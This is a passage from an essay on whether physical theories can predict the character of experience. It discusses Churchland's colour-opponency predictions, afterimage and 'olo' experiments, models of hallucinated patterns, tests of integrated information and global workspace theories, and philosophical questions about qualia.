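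If someone stares at a yellow circle for about twenty seconds and then looks at something as black as possible, the black–white channel should be near 0 while the blue–yellow channel is well below 50. The person should then see a patch that is as dark as the surrounding black but clearly blue. No surface looks like this, because a surface has to reflect some light to have a visible hue. The description sounds contradictory, but Churchland compares it to "invisible light", which must have sounded just as odd until physicists identified light with electromagnetic waves and found waves on either side of the visible range.

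Churchland printed coloured circles so that readers could check this for themselves, and gave two other ways to produce much the same blue. A person can stare at white and then look at a saturated blue, or stare at pale yellow and then look at dark grey, though the second method should produce a weaker blue. The model also predicts that, as they fade, the blue produced on black should lose its blueness but stay dark, and the one produced on blue should lose its darkness but stay blue.

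Staring at red and then looking at white should produce a green that is as bright as white and seems to glow. Staring at pale blue-green and then looking at a strong orange should produce an orange more intense than any surface can have. The same method should mostly fail for red and green, because the strongest ordinary reds and greens already lie close to the limits of their channel. This last prediction matters because an account that could explain any afterimage would give no reason to expect vivid new oranges but no vivid new reds.

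Churchland says that readers' reactions to his figures are not adequate grounds for accepting the theory, and that psychologists should repeat the tests on many people who do not know what to expect. His own 280 trials have the same weakness, because he knew each time what he was supposed to see.

### Which cells adapt?

A model can give good predictions and still be wrong about the cause. Churchland considered and rejected the idea that tired cones, rather than tired opponent cells, might produce afterimages, partly because he thought it predicted the wrong colours. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, measured the colours precisely and reached the opposite conclusion.

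In one experiment, 52 people stared at each of 24 colours for thirty seconds, then picked the closest match to their afterimage from nine comparison colours. In another, ten people looked at the centre of a coloured ring while a grey disc moved round it, which kept the afterimage fresh while they adjusted a second disc to match it. They did this for 72 colours. The afterimages bunched towards three hues instead of being exact opposites of the colours that produced them, as they should if each kind of cone becomes less sensitive in proportion to how strongly light has excited it. Across the 72 colours, the measured departures from exact opposites correlated at 0.88 with those predicted by cone adaptation, using a model with no adjustable parameters. People called the afterimage of red "blue" and that of green "pink", which is not what Hering's pairing of red with green would suggest.

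An earlier study, *The Constancy of Colored After-Images*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its participants looked at patches that sent the same mixture of wavelengths to the eye but appeared to have different colours because of their surroundings. The afterimage was usually complementary to the colour the person saw, which suggests that later stages of vision play a part. But the participants only named the afterimages' colours, and names are too coarse to distinguish an exact opposite from a near one. Witzel's evidence is better for identifying the precise hue, though it doesn't explain the effect of the surroundings.

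The prediction of the woman's afterimage still holds after the correction. Witzel's participants called the afterimage of blue "brown" and that of purple "green", and yellow is a reasonable guess for the afterimage of the colours between them. The prediction of a blue as dark as black is less secure. Witzel's formula subtracts a cone's response to the old colour from its response to the new surface, then divides the result by the response to the old colour. On a perfectly black surface this gives −1 for all three kinds of cone, whatever the old colour was, so taken literally the formula predicts no hue there. This does not yet refute Churchland, because Witzel measured afterimages only on grey and real black ink reflects a little light. But Churchland's strangest colours would be a good place to compare the two mechanisms.

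The claims that consciousness is emergent or that it is illusory could not be corrected in this way, because neither specifies which cells are responsible or what would happen if other cells were.

### Olo

Afterimages fade in seconds, which makes them hard to measure. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, produced a new colour that people could look at long enough to match against others.

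M cones respond to wavelengths between those that the other two kinds prefer, and the ranges overlap so much that any light that excites M cones also excites cones of another kind. The brain therefore never receives a signal from M cones alone in ordinary life. The researchers got round this by aiming light at individual cells. They mapped between one and two thousand cones in a patch of each participant's retina and identified each cone's type. They then tracked the eye's tiny movements and fired about 100,000 very small pulses of laser light a second at the chosen cones. The participant saw a small coloured square slightly to one side of the point they were looking at.

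The five participants, three of them authors of the paper, did not know which condition they were seeing. Together they made 222 colour matches. When the laser aimed only at M cones, they saw a colour that the researchers call "olo" and that participants described as teal, or as green with a little blue. In the crucial test, participants tried to match olo to nearly pure light of a single wavelength, the most saturated light there is. No such light was saturated enough, so everyone had to add white to olo to get a match, at wavelengths between 501 and 512 nanometres. Participants rated olo's saturation 4 out of 4, and that of the pure lights of similar hue 2.9 on average.

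The theory had predicted that a signal from M cones alone would lie outside the ordinary range of colours, that stray light would pull the colour back towards that of the laser, and that one laser would give a triangle of possible colours and another only a line. Participants' colour matches agreed with these predictions. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cones away from their targets, the new colours disappeared and participants saw the ordinary colour of the laser, which makes it hard to attribute the result to suggestion. However, the best fit to the data implies that about two-thirds of the light that cones caught went to neighbours of the target cell, so nobody has yet seen pure olo.

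Ren Ng, one of the researchers, had guessed beforehand that the colour would be the "greenest green you never saw", and told PsyPost's *Scientists create a new color never before seen by human eyes* that its blue-green hue surprised him. Churchland's equations also fail to predict that hue. If only the M cones are active, at 100, the green–red channel is at 0 and the blue–yellow channel at 75, which should be a strong green leaning towards yellow. A standard diagram of cone responses gives a better prediction, because a straight line from the point for pure M activity to white crosses the edge of the ordinary range among the blue-greens. Ng's surprise therefore shows that a prediction can be available before anyone has imagined what it describes. It does not support Broad's claim, made about the smell of ammonia, that nobody can know a new quality before experiencing it.

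### Tunnels, spirals and honeycombs

Some models predict the shapes people see when they hallucinate. In the 1920s the psychologist Heinrich Klüver took mescaline and noticed that the patterns he and others saw fell into four types: honeycombs or lattices, cobwebs, tunnels and spirals. In 2001 the mathematicians Paul Bressloff and Jack Cowan and their colleagues derived these types from a model of the wiring of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes.

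This area contains a distorted map of the visual field, in which the centre takes up far more room than the edges. The distortion turns circles around the point where a person is looking into parallel stripes on the cortex. Lines radiating from that point become stripes at right angles to these, and spirals become slanting stripes. In the model, nerve cells excite their near neighbours and inhibit cells further away. Activity is normally even across the cortex, but if a drug makes the cells more excitable, the even state becomes unstable and activity settles into regular stripes or blobs. According to the model, the person sees the stripes as tunnels, rays or spirals, depending on their direction. The 2001 model also included the long connections between cells that prefer edges at the same angle, which allowed it to produce honeycombs and cobwebs.

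Klüver's types were already known long before the model explained them. But anatomists had mapped the connections for other reasons, and the mathematics allows only a small family of patterns. The model gives no reason to expect the faces and landscapes that people also report on such drugs, which presumably depend on other parts of the brain. If people's simplest hallucinations were usually, say, scattered triangles, that would be evidence against the model.

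### How far do general theories go?

Models of colour and of hallucinated patterns each cover a small part of experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth describes a more general programme in his book *Being You*. According to *The Real Problem*, a review of the book, Seth leaves the hard problem aside and tries to explain, predict and control the particular features of experience.

On Seth's view, what people perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its signals. Redness is part of the brain's model of surfaces, and tracks how a surface would affect the cones under different kinds of light. People should therefore sometimes see red where no red light reaches the eye. The review includes a greenish picture of strawberries that look red, although the picture has no red pixels, only greys. Similarly, some people see the dress in a famous photograph as white and gold because they take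 the light to be bluish, while others see it as blue and black because they take it to be warm indoor light. The reviewer suggests that spending more time outdoors might change how someone sees the dress, which researchers could test.

Seth's examples of control concern the sense of having a body. If an experimenter strokes a rubber hand and a person's hidden hand at the same time, the person starts to feel that the rubber hand is part of their body and will flinch if someone threatens it. According to the theory, this happens because sight and touch agree, so stroking the hands out of sync should weaken the feeling.

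These are real predictions, but they come from the details about lighting and timing. The general claim that perception is the brain's best guess would fit seeing a strawberry as green as well as red. The reviewer's report that several old philosophical puzzles now feel resolved is weaker evidence for Seth's account than the strawberry example.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is more ambitious because it is meant to explain both why there is experience and why it has the character it has. It identifies consciousness with a network's power to affect itself, measured by a quantity called phi. In 2019 Andrew Haun and Tononi applied the theory to the feeling that space is extended. Any spot in the visual field lies inside larger spots, overlaps others and joins with its neighbours to make bigger ones. Haun and Tononi argue that a grid of nerve cells,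 each connected to those next to it, has a causal structure with the same relations, and that this is why space feels as it does. If so, changing the strength of the connections within the grid should change how space looks, even if the cells are just as active as before. A theory based only on which cells are firing gives no reason to expect this. The prediction is difficult to test because changing the connections normally changes the firing too.

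The largest test of the theory so far, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), instead compared it with global workspace theory. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out each theory's predictions before the study began. Supporters of both theories helped to design the study, and researchers committed to neither collected and analysed the data. Chalmers is a co-author of the study.

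The 256 participants watched for certain targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. The researchers concentrated on the pictures irrelevant to this task, to avoid confusing brain activity related to deciding with activity related to the experience of seeing. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

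Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex and predicted that activity there would last as long as a picture stayed in view. Some of the activity did, so the theory passed that test. It also predicted sustained synchrony between the early visual areas and the areas that respond to faces or objects. The researchers found only brief synchrony, although they had just twelve electrodes in the early visual areas. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The first burst occurred, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed both. The prefrontal cortex also did not seem to carry information about which individual face or object people were seeing, and there was only weak evidence that it registered which way a face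 was turned, though participants plainly saw both.

Both theories made predictions that could have proved wrong, unlike the claim that consciousness is emergent. But the study tested where and when brain activity occurs, not why a face looks as it does. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, supporters of either theory could change its claims about brain areas and keep its mathematical core. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that other theories share several of the failed predictions, so such an experiment counts against "a class of prediction" and not a theory. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Those tests will again look for activity in particular places at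 particular times.

The study does contain successful predictions about particular experiences. A computer identified whether someone was looking at a face or an object with more than 95% accuracy, using recordings from electrodes at the back of the brain. But it had been trained on recordings of the same categories, so what it learned resembles a list of correlations. The colour models are better in this respect because they also make predictions for colours that nobody has yet tested.

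### Relations and qualities

Horst (2005), in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, concluded that this kind of vision science explains some facts about how things look but does not close the explanatory gap around how they feel. The philosopher Ned Block made the same complaint about pain in 1997, writing that we have no idea how its neural basis explains why it feels "like this rather than some other way or no way at all" (quoted in McKilliam, *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*).

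Churchland thinks the dark blue answers critics who say that no physical theory can predict the character of an experience. He predicts that the colour will be as dark as black but have an obvious hue, nearer to blue than to any other. The prediction describes the new experience by comparing it with experiences that readers have already had. Someone who had never seen colours could work through the equations and make the same prediction without any idea what blue looks like. Churchland must also assume, beyond the equations, that a colour experience *is* a pattern of activity in the three channels. He does not claim to have shown that this must be so, only that it unifies and predicts a great deal, which is how scientists usually come to accept identities. Havrilla (2013), in *Complementing Churchland's Novel Strategy*, finds the role of the novel predictions in this argument ambiguous.

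The relations between colours do not fully determine how each colour looks to a person. In the equations, swapping the L and M cones flips the green–red channel, so that 70 becomes 30, and leaves the other two channels unchanged. Red and green are mirror images in this model, so it would fit equally well a person to whom ripe tomatoes look the way grass looks to everyone else. Blue and yellow lack this symmetry because strong yellow is lighter than strong blue. A person with those two swapped would find a lemon darker than a ripe plum, and would arrange colour samples differently from other people.

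Recent studies of colour similarity test whether people's real colour experience has any such mirror images. Genji Kawakita, Masafumi Oizumi and colleagues asked people to judge how similar pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours. They then used a computer to line up one group's judgements with another's, without labels identifying the colours. For groups with typical colour vision, this mostly matched each colour with itself. It also worked between groups of colour-blind people, but not between colour-blind and typical groups. If the two kinds of people had attached different names to the same structure, the computer should have been able to line them up too. So human colour experience seems to be asymmetrical enough for its structure alone to identify the colours, at least when the judgements are averaged over many people.

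These results rule out a swap that changes the pattern of similarities, but they cannot rule out a person whose experiences have exactly the same similarities and quite different qualities, because that person would give the same answers. Defenders of the structural approach doubt that this possibility means anything. Dennett argues in *A thought experiment* that colours only seem simple, and that experiencing one involves many reactions and expectations we tend not to notice. He imagines a Mr Clapgras, who wakes up to find that his emotional reactions to colours have reversed, although he can still name and sort colours as before. Something about his colour experience has changed, but Dennett thinks it would be a mistake to say that a simple quality of red has either stayed or gone, since nothing would be left to report if we took away every similarity, reaction and expectation.

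Critics can agree with that last claim, since they hold that we know the quality by having it. What a person can report and what a person has are the same thing only if illusionists, or some physicalists, are right, and the colour experiments do not test that. But the critics' complaint is now narrower. Block asked why an experience is like this "rather than some other way", and for colour, science can now answer this for every alternative that would change how colours compare with one another. The remaining questions are why the whole arrangement has any felt quality, and whether the same arrangement could have had a different one.

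### Who may claim the successes?

The hallucination model is a good example of weak emergence, since no single nerve cell is striped and the stripes follow from the connections between cells. But it doesn't prove that experience emerges from the brain, because Bressloff, Cowan and their colleagues derived their prediction from equations for those connections, and someone who rejected the word "emergent" could make the same prediction.

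Churchland's equations, together with the assumption that links them to colours, have the form of the general laws that strong emergentists need. A dualist could accept all his predictions by treating the link as a law of nature instead of an identity. This would be a respectable theory of colour, but its predictions would be Churchland's, and the dualist would have to add that the law could have been different.

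Illusionists can also adopt the model unchanged. They would say that the woman's channels reach 42 and 75, that introspection represents this state as a felt yellow, and that no felt yellow exists. The model's success supports their programme slightly, because it shows that researchers can predict detailed reports of colour without mentioning felt qualities. It doesn't favour illusionism over a physicalist realism like Churchland's, which predicts the same reports. The model also doesn't explain how the illusion arises, so illusionists still have to add a mechanism from a theory such as Graziano's.
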